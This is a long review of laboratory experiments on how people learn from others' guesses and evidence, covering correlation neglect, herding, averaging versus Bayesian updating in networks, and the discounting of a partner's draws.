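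The cleanest demonstration used computers in place of other people. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), subjects estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally good estimate, so the best answer was the average of the four. In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some subjects saw those four numbers. Others saw A's 12 and the average of A's estimate with each of the other three: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's number can work out B's 9 from the average of 10.5. But a subject in the second group who averages the four numbers shown gets 9.88, because A's estimate then carries 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

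Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject on a scale from 0 (the best answer) to 1 (that simple average). The median score was 0.68 with the overlapping messages and 0.05 with the separate ones. Raising the stakes barely helped, as the median was still 0.65. Most people either corrected fully for the overlap or hardly at all, which the medians don't show.

The subjects could do the arithmetic, but their main difficulty was noticing that the messages overlapped. Correlation neglect nearly vanished when they had only two messages to combine. It also became rare when they worked with both the separate and the overlapping messages, which drew their attention to the difference. People in a real group may find the overlap much harder to notice, since nobody shows them who has listened to whom.

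In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018), each participant in a queue saw a private whole number and earned more the closer their entry came to the sum of their own number and the numbers of everyone before them. When people went one at a time, they only had to add their own number to the last entry, and about 75% did so. Participants earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

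In another version, four people moved at a time, which made the right answer much less obvious. Suppose the first four people have numbers that sum to 5 and enter them truthfully. Each of the next four should add 5 to their own number. If their own numbers are 1, 0, −2 and 4, they enter 6, 5, 3 and 9, which sum to 23. That total includes the first group's 5 four times, so someone in the third group should subtract three times 5 to get 8, then add their own number. Someone who adds up only the latest entries starts from 23, and someone who adds up every entry on the screen starts from 28.

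Participants in the third group made some subtraction of this kind about 35% of the time, perhaps more often than one would expect. The rest of the time they didn't, and as a result most games ended with entries about ten times too far from zero. On average, people would have earned more by entering their own number. So observing others can make people worse off even when nobody lies and the task doesn't involve probability.

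Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested what this means for longer sequences. They recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in sequences of 40 to guess which of two states was true. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. Guessing from a private signal alone would be right 69% of the time. Seeing others' guesses raised accuracy among the last eight people in each sequence by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks and 4.1 points in dense ones.

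Perfect Bayesians would do far better than either group. Dasaratha and He calculated that they would be right at least 96.8% of the time by position 33 of a dense network, so a sparse network could improve their accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. People who treated every guess as independent evidence would be right about 88% of the time on sparse networks and 78% on dense ones. On a dense network, nearly everyone sees the first few guesses and many later guesses influenced by them, so these people would count an early mistake many times.

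The last eight people went against their own signals about equally often on sparse networks (138 times) and dense ones (136 times). But they were right 82% of those times on the sparse networks and only 71% on the dense ones, so the difference came from the quality of the guesses they followed. In a follow-up experiment, the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses, so their own guesses were independent. The ranking then reversed: people who saw many guesses were right 72.5% of the time, and people who saw few were right 68.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the overlap caused the lower accuracy on dense networks. The exact ratio of two to one is less certain, because the difference of 4.6 points has a standard error of about 2.

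### How people can make both mistakes

People can give each earlier choice too little weight and still give a long row of choices too much, because they count the choices too often. In a 2004 experiment, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found signs of both errors. According to *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018), subjects seemed to count the guesses for each option and treat every guess as carrying the same small amount of information, wherever it came in the sequence.

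Suppose a subject counts each earlier guess as log-odds of 0.15. Two red guesses then add up to 0.30, so a subject who draws a green ball, worth 0.405, guesses green. The two guesses are actually worth 0.81, so the subject should guess red. Ten red guesses add up to 1.5, but they are still worth only 0.81 if everyone from the third person on was just following the first two. In that case, a subject with a green signal that is 80% accurate, worth 1.39, should guess green but guesses red.

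March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, observed much the same pattern. Seven subjects with signals that were 67% accurate guessed in public, while others watched and made private guesses with signals that were 57%, 67% or 86% accurate. People with the weakest signals were too reluctant to follow a single guess that contradicted their signal. People with the strongest signals should never have followed the crowd, because the public guesses never held more information than two of the 67% signals. Yet on average they followed it once the contrary guesses outnumbered the others by at least four. People with the strongest signals would have done better if they had seen no guesses.

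The two mistakes also had different causes. When the public guesses came from computers that subjects knew to be perfect Bayesians, people with weak and medium signals learned rather well from a few contrary guesses. So their stubbornness with human predecessors came mostly from wrong expectations about how those people chose. Trust does not explain why people with strong signals gave in. They gave in even when March and Ziegelmeyer showed them the public signals themselves, which were independent, and gave in more with the computers' guesses. So correlation neglect only partly explains why crowds are too persuasive.

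Not every study finds both errors. Angrisani and colleagues estimated how much weight subjects gave each earlier signal when they stated probabilities one at a time. Subjects gave all of these signals too little weight, and they gave early signals no more than late ones, so there was no sign of double counting. Eyster and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their adding task. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that people trust their predecessors more when the task is simple. The number of people who move at once probably matters too, since double counting in Eyster and colleagues' task was mild when subjects moved one at a time and severe when four moved together.

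### Nobody gets to reconsider

These experiments measure how people weigh what they see, but they cannot show whether a group would reach consensus. The first person in a queue guesses after seeing only one ball and never learns what anyone else guessed. If the sixth person disagrees with the first, both may have followed Bayes' rule perfectly, because the sixth had more information. The theorems about agreement apply to people who keep learning each other's opinions and can change their own.

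These experiments also don't let subjects guess again, and it is hard to predict from a single guess what would happen if they could. Someone who gives others too little weight at first might change their mind after seeing them repeat the same guess several times, or might never change it. Correlation neglect could become worse, because people would hear their own earlier opinions repeated by their neighbours and mistake them for new evidence, as happens under the averaging rule. The group might then agree quickly on a wrong answer.

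## Repeated guessing in small networks: Bayesian or averaging? (2005 to 2020)

From 2005 onwards, economists published experiments in which people could revise their guesses. Each subject gets only one private signal, at the start. Everyone guesses the state at the same time, sees some of the others' guesses, and guesses again, for several rounds. A network determines whose guesses each subject sees, and those people are the subject's *neighbours*.

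The design combines repeated interaction, as in McKelvey and Page's experiment, with simple guesses, as in the queue experiments. Gale and Kariv's theorem implies that perfect Bayesians should normally still end in agreement. But a neighbour's third guess can be very hard to interpret, since it may depend on people one cannot see. Researchers therefore compared Bayes' rule with a much simpler rule that people might use instead.

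### The averaging rule

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the *averaging rule* in 1974. Each person states a number, such as a probability, and then replaces it with a weighted average of their own last number and their neighbours' last numbers. If people can say only "red" or "green", each person goes with the majority among their own last guess and their neighbours' last guesses. In a tie, they usually keep their last guess. People can follow the rule without remembering rounds before the last one or knowing the structure of the network.

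An averager and a Bayesian make the same guesses in the first two rounds but can differ from the third. In round one, both guess according to their own signal. In round two, both follow the majority of the first guesses they can see, including their own, because each guess reveals one equally accurate signal.

The difference shows in a star network, where the person in the centre sees everyone and the others, the leaves, see only the centre. Suppose that in a five-person star, the centre and one leaf have drawn green balls and the other three leaves have drawn red.

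| Round | Centre | Three leaves with red balls | Leaf with a green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Red | Green |
| 2 | Red | Red | Green |
| 3, if all are Bayesian | Red | Red | Red |
| 3, if all are averagers | Red | Red | Green |

The centre sees all the first guesses, so its second guess reflects all five signals. The leaves with red balls face a tie in round two, and here they keep their guess. Bayesian leaves should copy the centre from round three on, whatever they drew. The leaf with the green ball can even work out what everyone else drew. The centre would have switched from green to red only if at least three leaves had drawn red, so the other three must all have done so.

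An averaging leaf with a green ball sees one red guess, which ties with their own green one, so they keep green. The group stays split four to one permanently. Under this rule, averaging leaves on a star never change their guess, because their one neighbour can't outvote them. If the leaves instead always switch when there is a tie, the centre and the leaves end up swapping colours every round. If they toss a coin, they eventually agree, but sometimes on green.

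*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) attributes the difference to how people regard the person at the centre of the network. Bayesians know that the centre's second guess reflects everyone's signal, while averagers treat the centre like any other peer.

### Three people who allow for mistakes

Choi, Gale and Kariv (2012), who published their first results in 2005, put three people in each network and gave them signals that were correct two-thirds of the time. In the complete network, everyone saw everyone else. In the star, A saw B and C, who saw only A. In the circle, A saw B, B saw C and C saw A. Each session had 15 games of six rounds. In some sessions everyone got a signal, while in others each person had a two-thirds or one-third chance of getting one.

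The examples in *Confronting Theory with Experimental Data and vice versa* (Kariv, 2009) show that missing signals make the reasoning surprisingly subtle. Suppose each person has a two-thirds chance of receiving a signal, but only A receives one, and it is red. B and C have to guess blindly in round one, and both happen to choose green.

In the complete network, A sees two green guesses. Each multiplies the odds of green by 11/7, since it probably came from someone with a signal. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.5, which outweighs the factor of 2 from A's own red signal, so A switches to green. B and C each see one red guess and one green guess, which cancel out, so they can stay with green. All three then agree on green, although the only signal anyone received was red.

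In the star, B and C see only A's red guess. They have no evidence of their own, so they switch to red just as A switches to green. A infers from their switch that neither had a signal, because someone with a green signal would have trusted it over A's guess. A goes back to red, and by round four all three are guessing red, so they make better use of the evidence than in the complete network, even though they have fewer links.

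Kariv describes a real group with the same signals, first guesses and network. Its members guessed as predicted for two rounds, but in round three A stayed with green and B and C joined A. All three guessed green again in round four. A and B switched to red in round five, although the latest guesses gave them no obvious reason to, and C switched in round six.

The theory of perfect Bayesians gives some of these guesses a probability of zero, so a single slip is enough to contradict it. Choi and his co-authors therefore used *quantal response equilibrium*, a model that McKelvey had developed with Thomas Palfrey in the 1990s. In this model, people make mistakes, but make fewer when a mistake costs more, and they know that others make mistakes too. The probability that someone guesses red is

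1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

Here x is the expected payoff from guessing red minus the expected payoff from guessing green, and β measures how sensitive people are to that difference. If β is zero, they guess at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the guess with the higher expected payoff.

Suppose a correct guess pays 1 and β is 6. Someone with a red signal expects 2/3 from guessing red and 1/3 from guessing green, so x is 1/3 and they guess red 88% of the time. Because of the slips, a first guess is right 63% of the time instead of 67%, so others should give it log-odds of about 0.52 instead of 0.69.

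Someone with a green signal who sees two red guesses would put the probability of red at 67% if they thought the others never slipped, and would guess red 88% of the time. Allowing for slips lowers the probability to 59% and the rate of guessing red to 74%. Some reluctance to follow others is therefore reasonable, as in the queue experiments.

Choi and his co-authors estimated β one round at a time. The errors in round one determined how much a first guess should count in round two, and so on. The estimates were positive and highly significant, so subjects tended to make the choices that were optimal under the theory. An earlier working paper on the experiments, *A Theory and Experiments of Learning in Social Networks*, reports that the model with errors fits better than the one without, though this is a weak test because the model without errors allows for no mistakes.

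In a separate 2012 paper, Choi sorted the same kind of behaviour into types by how many rounds a subject keeps learning from new guesses. The lowest type guesses at random, the next uses only their own signal, the next also uses their neighbours' first guesses, and so on. Agranov and colleagues report that the most common type was close to Bayesian.

These results were encouraging for Bayes' rule, but three people are too few for a demanding test. In a complete network where everyone has a signal, averagers and Bayesians both follow the majority from round two, so good results there don't favour either rule. Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015), two of whom ran the experiments, also acknowledge in their survey *Networks in the laboratory* that the Bayesian model did not fit behaviour well in some of the networks and that individuals differed a good deal.

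### Four, five and seven people

Averaging matched people's estimates better than Bayesian theory in a 2012 experiment by Luca Corazzini and colleagues, which the survey describes. Four people each received a whole number and had 12 rounds to estimate the average of the four numbers. In one network, everyone saw the same person's estimates, and that person saw only one other person's. Bayesians would give each number 25% of the weight. If everyone averaged with equal weights, the number held by the person everyone saw would get 42% of the weight in the final estimate, and the number held by the one person they watched would get 32%. Subjects' estimates broadly followed the averaging pattern. But this was the only network in the experiment where the two rules led to different results, so the finding is hard to generalise.

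Manuel Mueller-Frank and Claudia Neri (2015) returned to red-or-green guesses, using groups of five or seven and signals that were correct two-thirds of the time. Agranov and colleagues compare such experiments by how often everyone ends on the right guess, which in their own study means the guess most signals support. In Mueller-Frank and Neri's groups of five, everyone ended on the right guess in 70% of games on a complete network and 46.5% on a star.

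Bayesians who knew the network would reach 100% on both networks. Averagers would also reach 100% on the complete network, but on the star they would succeed only if all four leaves drew the same colour, which has a probability of 21%. The groups on the star did better than averagers who keep their guess in a tie, and much worse than Bayesians. Subjects in at least one version of the experiment knew only who their own neighbours were. A leaf who does not know that the centre sees everyone has much less reason to copy the centre, so the shortfall on the star may be partly reasonable. The shortfall on the complete network cannot be justified this way, because everyone there could see all four of the other guesses.

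Mueller-Frank and Neri's own explanation is *quasi-Bayesian* updating, which they define in *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks* (2021) as treating other people's actions as if they were based only on those people's private signals. This amounts to correlation neglect repeated every round, and the averaging rule is a special case of it. Neri (2014) reports strong evidence for quasi-Bayesian updating in a laboratory network.

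Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, used networks of seven people and varied what subjects knew about the network. Some knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many neighbours people in the network had, and some saw the whole network. Subjects who looked only at their neighbours' last guesses and averaged them would behave the same way in all three cases. But the information changed the share of correct guesses, which is good evidence against a pure averaging rule.

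Averaging still matched more individual decisions than Bayes' rule did. In an early version of the study, subjects in certain positions followed averaging in 80% to 98% of the cases where the two rules disagreed, according to the survey by Choi and colleagues. But both rules correctly predicted only about 25% to 30% of the opinions on which groups settled. Agranov and colleagues also report that everyone ended up correct in only 27% of the games in which Bayesians would all have been right.

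This figure is not directly comparable with the 70% for groups of five. Grimm and Mengel always gave the correct signal to exactly four of the seven people, the narrowest possible majority. In groups of five with signals that are two-thirds accurate, the split is that narrow only about half the time.

Grimm and Mengel found that a modified averaging rule fitted better, in which people give their own signal more weight when more of their neighbours can see one another. This makes some sense, because neighbours who see one another may be repeating the same evidence. Subjects seemed to notice this possible repetition but to correct for it more crudely than a Bayesian would. The modified rule also fitted better than both standard rules in two further networks they tested.

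### Villagers and students

Most of these studies tested which single rule fits everyone best. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, instead used a model in which each person is either a Bayesian or an averager. The Bayesians know how common each type is, but have to infer each person's type from people's guesses.

They ran the same experiment with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. Groups of seven played on three networks chosen to make Bayesians and averagers behave differently. Each subject drew from a bag in which five of the seven balls had the right colour, and saw a picture of the whole network. Subjects also kept a record of their neighbours' past guesses, so poor memory should not have mattered much. After each round a random draw decided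 whether the game went on, and games lasted six rounds on average. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned a villager 100 rupees, which together with the 20-rupee participation fee came to just under a day's wage.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked for four kinds of behaviour that Bayesians in a group of Bayesians would never show.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A tightly knit group stays on a wrong guess that Bayesians would have abandoned | 94.6% | 30.3% |
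| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone reacts to a neighbour who sees nothing they cannot see themselves | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone has enough information to know which colour most signals favour, but still changes their guess as an averager would | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The five-person star illustrates the last three. A leaf should copy the centre, because the centre sees everything the leaf sees. (Agranov and colleagues later corrected the general condition by adding that the neighbour must also be better informed than all one's other neighbours.) The centre should ignore the leaves after round one, because their later guesses contain no new information for it. Once the centre knows which colour most of the signals favour, it should never change its guess again.

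Low scores on the first two rows are evidence against Bayesian reasoning only if everyone is Bayesian and knows that the others are too. A student who suspects that a well-placed neighbour just averages may be right not to copy them. The last two rows are a stricter test, because Bayesians should avoid those mistakes whatever they think of the others. The villagers made them almost every time, and the students made them in about three cases out of five. Some of the samples are small, and the 30.3% for students comes from only 33 cases.

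Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated which mixture of types made the observed guesses most likely. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The villagers might therefore include no Bayesians, and the difference between the two groups is a little less than twice its standard error. When the researchers analysed each person's decisions separately instead of the whole course of a game, the estimates were 10% and 40%.

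The difference probably reflects something about the subjects, since it appears in all four rows of the table. The students had much more formal education than the villagers, but the two groups also differed in many other ways, so it is hard to say which of these explains the result. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2015) first presented the study in a working paper that covered only the villagers. Readers of that version could easily have concluded that hardly anyone reasons like a Bayesian.

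### How averaging traps tightly knit groups

The first row of the table is about what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a *clan*, a set of at least two people who each have at least as many neighbours inside the set as outside it. If all the members of a clan are averagers and they ever make the same guess, they will never change it.

The proof works by counting votes. Suppose three friends all see one another and guess red, and one of them also sees two outsiders, who guess green. That friend counts three votes for red, including their own, and two for green, so they stay with red. The other two friends have fewer outside contacts, so they stay with red as well. The same happens in every later round, even if everyone else in a network of thousands guesses green or the outsiders have been guessing green for a hundred rounds.

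A Bayesian in the same position could switch to green, because they would know that their friends' repeated red guesses add no information to the first ones. They would also know that an outsider who keeps guessing green may be drawing on information from many people further away.

This kind of trap can stop large networks from learning. With signals that are 5/7 accurate, three friends all draw the wrong colour about 2.3% of the time. The chance that all three draw the wrong colour and are also averagers is 1.7% if 10% of people are Bayesians, and 0.3% if half are. These are minimum figures for how often such a clan gets stuck, because it can also agree on the wrong guess later. A fixed share of such groups will be stuck from the first round, however large the network grows. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that a network fails to learn fully if clans of limited size continue to make up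 a positive share of it as it grows.

They also simulated averaging on maps of the social networks in 75 Indian villages, using signals that were 60% accurate. On average, about 20% to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong guess, and in one village more than 45% did.

The trap depends on people being able to say only "red" or "green". If averagers could state exact probabilities, a small change outside the clan would slightly shift the opinions inside it, and these shifts could build up over many rounds. Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that averagers who exchange exact numbers learn the truth in large networks where nobody has too many neighbours. If people round their numbers, they can get stuck again.

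### Where neither rule fits

Averaging predicts individual guesses better than Bayes' rule in most networks of more than three people. But these comparisons put Bayes' rule at an unrealistic disadvantage, because they model Bayesians who assume that nobody ever makes a careless mistake. By round four of the Indian and Mexican experiments, at least one person in 58% of sessions had seen something that such a Bayesian would consider impossible, so the analysis of individual decisions had to stop at round three.

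The natural remedy would be the quantal response model from the three-person experiments, but it takes far too much computation with seven people. If nobody makes mistakes, each of the 128 possible sets of signals leads to one sequence of guesses. Once mistakes are allowed, any sequence is possible, and seven people could have produced about 34 billion different ones by round six. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculate that if the simplest Bayesian model took one second to run, the version with mistakes would take about 377 million years. So nobody has shown that, in groups of seven, averaging fits people's guesses better than a Bayesian model that allows for mistakes. Subjects could not do this calculation either, so they must be using some kind of shortcut.

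Some of the evidence for averaging could also be explained by stubbornness. People who never change their guess will stay in a wrong clan and fail to copy a better-informed neighbour, so they can produce high numbers in the first two rows of the table. The last row is better evidence that the villagers were following their neighbours, because it counts only people who changed their guess.

The results on complete networks fit neither rule well. Everyone in a complete network sees all the first guesses, so unless there is a tie, both averagers and Bayesians should be correct from round two on. Yet at least one person was wrong at the end of 30% of Mueller-Frank and Neri's games on a complete network of five. Agranov and colleagues found a similar shortfall with 18 people.

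Random slips could explain a figure of this size. If each of five people slips 7% of the time, all five will be right in any one round about 70% of the time. In round two of Chandrasekhar and colleagues' experiment, where both rules imply following the local majority, people departed from it more often than that, about 13% of the time in both India and Mexico. The researchers treat these departures as random mistakes.

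But random slips should affect people in the majority as often as people in the minority, and most should disappear in the next round. If the departures come mainly from people in the minority who stick to their own signal, the departures are not random and may last much longer. Both rules assume that in round two people give their own first guess the same weight as anyone else's. People who give it more weight will depart from both rules on a complete network, even though they can see everyone's first guess.

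## Do people discount evidence that comes through others? (2012 to 2026)

People who follow their own ball when most of the others guess differently may doubt that the others guessed sensibly. They may also give less weight to a ball simply because someone else drew it. The doubt can be reasonable, and it should fade if people can see the others' balls as well as their guesses. Favoring one's own evidence is inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning, and it could persist even when people can see the others' balls.

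### How shared evidence can drive opinions apart

When two Bayesians with the same prior see the same balls drawn from an urn, the shared evidence normally soon outweighs what each saw privately. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) designed a task in which the opposite happens. The right answer depends on two unknown facts, and people have private evidence about only one of them.

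They illustrate this with a country deciding whether to help rebels overthrow a foreign dictator. The answer depends on whether the rebels would be friendlier than the dictator, and people have formed different views of the dictator over the years. News about the rebels may lead everyone to the same opinion of them. But those who dislike the dictator then become surer that the country should intervene, while those who think better of him become surer that it should not.

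In the laboratory version, each urn had two compartments. One held red and green balls and the other held white and black balls, with three of one colour and one of the other in each compartment. The four possible urns were equally likely. Subjects bet on whether the urn's majority colours put it in Group 1 (red with black, or green with white) or Group 2 (red with white, or green with black).

Each subject first drew one ball privately from the red-and-green compartment. A red ball alone gives no reason to prefer either group. But if everyone then sees a black ball, someone with a red ball should think Group 1 is 62.5% likely, and someone with a green ball should think the same of Group 2. As more black balls appear, the two should increasingly agree about the second compartment, while their beliefs about the bet move towards 75% for opposite groups.

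Fourteen public draws followed the private one. In "separate" sets they all came from the white-and-black compartment. In "joint" sets they came from both compartments, so public red and green balls could eventually outweigh the private one. The table uses Andreoni and Mylovanov's formulas to show how often Bayesians with different private balls would prefer different groups. It assumes that draws in joint sets alternate between the compartments, starting with the white-and-black one.

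| Public draws so far | Separate sets | Joint sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 38% |
| 9 | 100% | 21% |
| 13 | 100% | 13% |

After an even number of draws in a separate set, white and black can tie, leaving everyone indifferent, so disagreement is only 63% likely after two draws but 97% likely after 14.

The 48 undergraduates in the experiment broadly behaved as predicted. Disagreement tended to rise in separate sets and fall in joint ones. The main exception was in the first round, when about one in five subjects clearly favoured one group, even though they had seen only their private ball and should have been indifferent. Unlike other betting errors, this one did not become rarer with practice.

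### When the disagreement becomes public

After the last draw, Andreoni and Mylovanov told the six subjects in each session the total number of bets they had placed on each group so far, and let them bet once more. Bayesians who trust one another should then stop disagreeing. Suppose four of the six have drawn red and two have drawn green, and the second compartment is almost certainly mostly black. More of the bets will then be on Group 1. Everyone who infers the private draws from the bets, including the two who drew green, should consider Group 1 about 90% likely.

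Subjects still disagreed in 9 of the 24 sets, though only 16 of the 144 final decisions went against the majority. Across all sessions, two of those 16 came in the first set, five in the second and nine in the third, so experience did not seem to help.

To measure how much people relied on the totals, Andreoni and Mylovanov compared each person's final bets with the earlier ones. Each extra bet that a subject had earlier placed on one group over the other moved that subject's final bets by 0.039, while each extra bet by someone else moved them by 0.015. The two numbers should be equal if everyone is rational and knows that the others are too. The ratio is close to the one Weizsäcker found in queues.

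The size of the discount varied widely between people. Those who had favoured a group in round one without any evidence gave their own bets more than ten times as much weight as other people's. Those who had bet correctly in round one gave their own bets a weight of 0.028 and other people's 0.019, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the overall discount therefore comes from a minority who were bad at the task and almost ignored everyone else.

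Some doubt about the others was justified, since one in five had bet without any evidence. But ignoring the totals was usually a mistake, because most bets favoured the right group in 21 of the 24 sets. In a separate set, a Bayesian who relies on a single private ball is eventually right about 75% of the time, compared with about 90% for one who knows all six.

Even modest doubt about each other's bets can stop rational people from agreeing. Two people with opposite private balls might put the probability of Group 1 at 75% and 25%. If they trust each other completely, seeing each other's bets should bring both to 50%. But if each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other bets at random, each should treat the other's bet as only 70% accurate, compared with 75% for their own ball. They end up at about 56% and 44%, so they still prefer different groups.

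Andreoni and Mylovanov concluded that people distrust other people's decisions. They pointed out that disagreement faded in the joint sets, where the experimenter supplied the missing evidence directly. This comparison is suggestive, but the sets also differed in other ways. In joint sets, subjects saw up to about seven public red and green balls, one at a time, whereas in separate sets they had to infer five other people's balls from two totals at the end. Nobody ever saw another subject's private ball, so the experiment didn't test whether people would discount that evidence too.

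### Evidence that a partner drew

Conlon et al. tested this with 500 adults in Chennai, India, in 2019. Subjects guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, knowing the number was between 4 and 16. Each round had two sets of draws, each of one, five or nine balls. In one round a subject drew both sets, and in another the subject drew one set and a partner drew the other from the same urn. The two then talked face to face for as long as they liked before each made a final guess in private. The researchers paid for one randomly chosen guess and split the money equally between the partners, so neither could gain by hiding or ignoring evidence.

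Subjects raised their guess by 0.52 for each extra red ball (red minus white) in the second set when they had drawn it themselves, but by only 0.24, or 54% less, when their partner had drawn it. If a partner drew four red balls and one white, for example, the subject raised the guess by about 0.7, compared with 1.6 if the subject had drawn them. A Bayesian would have raised it by about 2.2, so people under-reacted even to their own draws. The mistake cost subjects money, since an extra ball of their own raised expected earnings by 3.31 rupees and an extra ball of their partner's by only 0.57.

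The partners might have communicated badly, since their conversations lasted 48 seconds on average and 17% of them involved no sharing of information. So in another round, before the partners could talk, the experimenter told each subject exactly what the other had drawn. The discount grew, with subjects responding 86% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Talking afterwards reduced the gap to 46%, even though the subjects already knew all the relevant facts. Perhaps they found the experimenter's report more believable when their partner confirmed it.

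If so, some of the discount might reflect distrust of the experimenter. In early 2020, Conlon et al. put both partners in the same booth, where each watched the other draw, so neither had to trust anyone's report. Subjects still responded 41% less to their partner's balls than to their own. The pandemic cut this second experiment short at 292 of a planned 800 people, so its figures are imprecise.

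In 2022, researchers recruited 4,489 people online in the United States and Britain for a third experiment. Participants clicked to draw balls from an animated urn, and the researchers randomised whether they saw their own draws or their partner's first. The table shows how much less people responded to a partner's draws than to their own in the three experiments.

| How people learned of the partner's draws | Chennai, 2019 | Chennai, 2020 | Online, 2022 |
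|---|---|---|---|
| In conversation | 54% | 87% | |
| From a summary by the experimenter or computer | 86% | 58% | 17% |
| By watching each draw | | 41% | 19% |
| By watching each draw, with their own draws also appearing automatically | | | 4% |

The discount was much smaller online. Conlon et al. suggest that people may hardly see a partner they never meet as another person, and that clicking a button may be less engaging than drawing a ball by hand. The online subjects also had about twice as many years of schooling, but less educated people did not show a stronger effect within any of the three experiments.

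### What the partner experiments rule out

The version in the shared booth is the most informative about distrust, because a subject who watches a partner draw a ball does not need to rely on the partner's honesty, memory or reasoning. The draw is random, so the partner's skill does not affect how much evidence the ball provides.

The online experiment tested several other explanations for the discount. It remained when the two people's draws appeared in identical animations, so presentation was not the cause. Doubling the payment for accuracy made no noticeable difference, and neither did barring the partner from guessing, which should have removed any wish to beat them. Most people were not discounting deliberately, since 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, yet these people still responded 15% less to the partner's.

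Forgetting may partly explain the discount. When asked without warning, 60% of people could recall their own last draws and 55% their partner's. Among people who remembered both perfectly, the discount was 9%, which is only marginally significant. The researchers did not vary memory experimentally, so it is hard to say how much of the effect forgetting explains.

The last row of the table gives the best clue to why people discount their partner's evidence. The discount fell to 4% when people no longer had to click for their own draws and only the words "your" and "partner's" distinguished the two sets. That is too small to distinguish from zero, although some discount remains in a more detailed model of the same data. Conlon et al. think people give more attention to evidence they acted to get. This would matter outside the laboratory, because people often have to act to get their own evidence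 but only hear about other people's.

### Distrust, or a preference for one's own evidence?

A general reluctance to use other people's balls is compatible with both Conlon and colleagues' results and those of Andreoni and Mylovanov, whose subjects used evidence well when the experimenter showed it to them directly. All six subjects saw the public balls in the joint sets on equal terms, so nobody had reason to think of them as another person's evidence.

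The 2019 experiment in Chennai also included a more direct comparison. In one round, the experimenter told subjects their partner's first guess and the number of draws behind it, instead of the draws themselves. If people distrusted their partner's reasoning, they should have given the guess less weight than the draws. Subjects discounted guesses by 85% and draws by 86%. However, they already gave the draws so little weight that distrust could hardly have lowered it further.

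Other experiments provide better evidence of distrust. March and Ziegelmeyer's subjects learned more readily from Bayesian computers than from people, and De Filippis and colleagues' students grew too doubtful of a predecessor who contradicted their own signal. The students' bias disappeared when they saw both signals themselves, but this now seems weaker evidence of distrust. Both signals were then their own, so Conlon and colleagues' explanation would predict the same result.

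People also discounted their partner's evidence when they had none of their own for it to conflict with. Some of the online subjects made their first guess after seeing only their partner's draws, and they responded 17% less than people who had seen only their own.

People may also trust the wrong sources without being too distrustful overall. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which incentives made some subjects more accurate than others. Few people consistently understood even which way the incentives affected accuracy, and many ignored them when combining conflicting answers from several peers. They could thus give too little weight to more accurate sources and too much to less accurate ones.

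In *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had subjects choose between a private signal and social information. They found no overall bias towards private signals, although individuals varied widely. Subjects had to act to get other people's guesses too, which may have made those guesses feel less second-hand.

Distrust of others and a preference for one's own evidence probably both contribute to the discount. Distrust can't easily explain the discount in the shared booth, but the results with computer predecessors show that trust matters too. It is less clear how much each cause contributes. Andreoni and Mylovanov's more competent subjects gave other people's bets about a third less weight than their own, which is close to the 31% to 33% discount that Conlon and colleagues' detailed model gives for the online subjects who clicked for their draws. Andreoni and Mylovanov's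 estimate is so imprecise that the true discount could be zero. If it were reliable, a preference for one's own evidence might explain nearly all of the discount among people who understand the task.

Either cause can prevent agreement. Suppose two people face the 60% urns from the beginning. One has drawn three red balls and the other two green ones, and each has seen all five. Both should put red at 60%. If each counts the other's balls at half their value, the first person has a surplus of two red balls and puts red at 69%. The second has a surplus of half a green ball and puts red at 45%. They guess different colours, and repeating their guesses won't help, because neither has any evidence left to reveal.

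### Disagreement that people don't notice

The two people in that example would at least know that they disagreed. *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2023; accepted by the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026) gives experimental evidence that people often don't know this. Evdokimov and Garfagnini recruited 672 people online and gave them a seven-question test with tempting wrong answers. One question asks for the price of a widget if a mug costs $2 more and the two together cost $2.30. Many people answer 30 cents, but the right answer is 15.

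Each person was then paired with a partner. Both saw the same 30 draws from an urn in which two of the three balls had the urn's colour, and neither received private signals. After each draw, they stated the probability that the urn was orange and estimated what their partner had stated. Two people who used Bayes' rule, and knew this about each other, would have stated the same probability every time and expected to do so.

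People differed widely in how much weight they gave a new ball. In the online appendix to their article, Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimate that subjects gave a new ball about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Their estimates imply about 7% of the deserved weight for people who got every test question wrong and 42% for those who got them all right. Low scorers took longer to answer than high scorers, so carelessness is probably not the main explanation.

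Suppose four more orange balls than purple ones have been drawn. A Bayesian would put the probability of the orange urn at 94%. If we ignore that people give older evidence slightly less weight, someone with a perfect test score would put it at about 76%, and someone who saw the same balls but scored zero would put it at about 55%.

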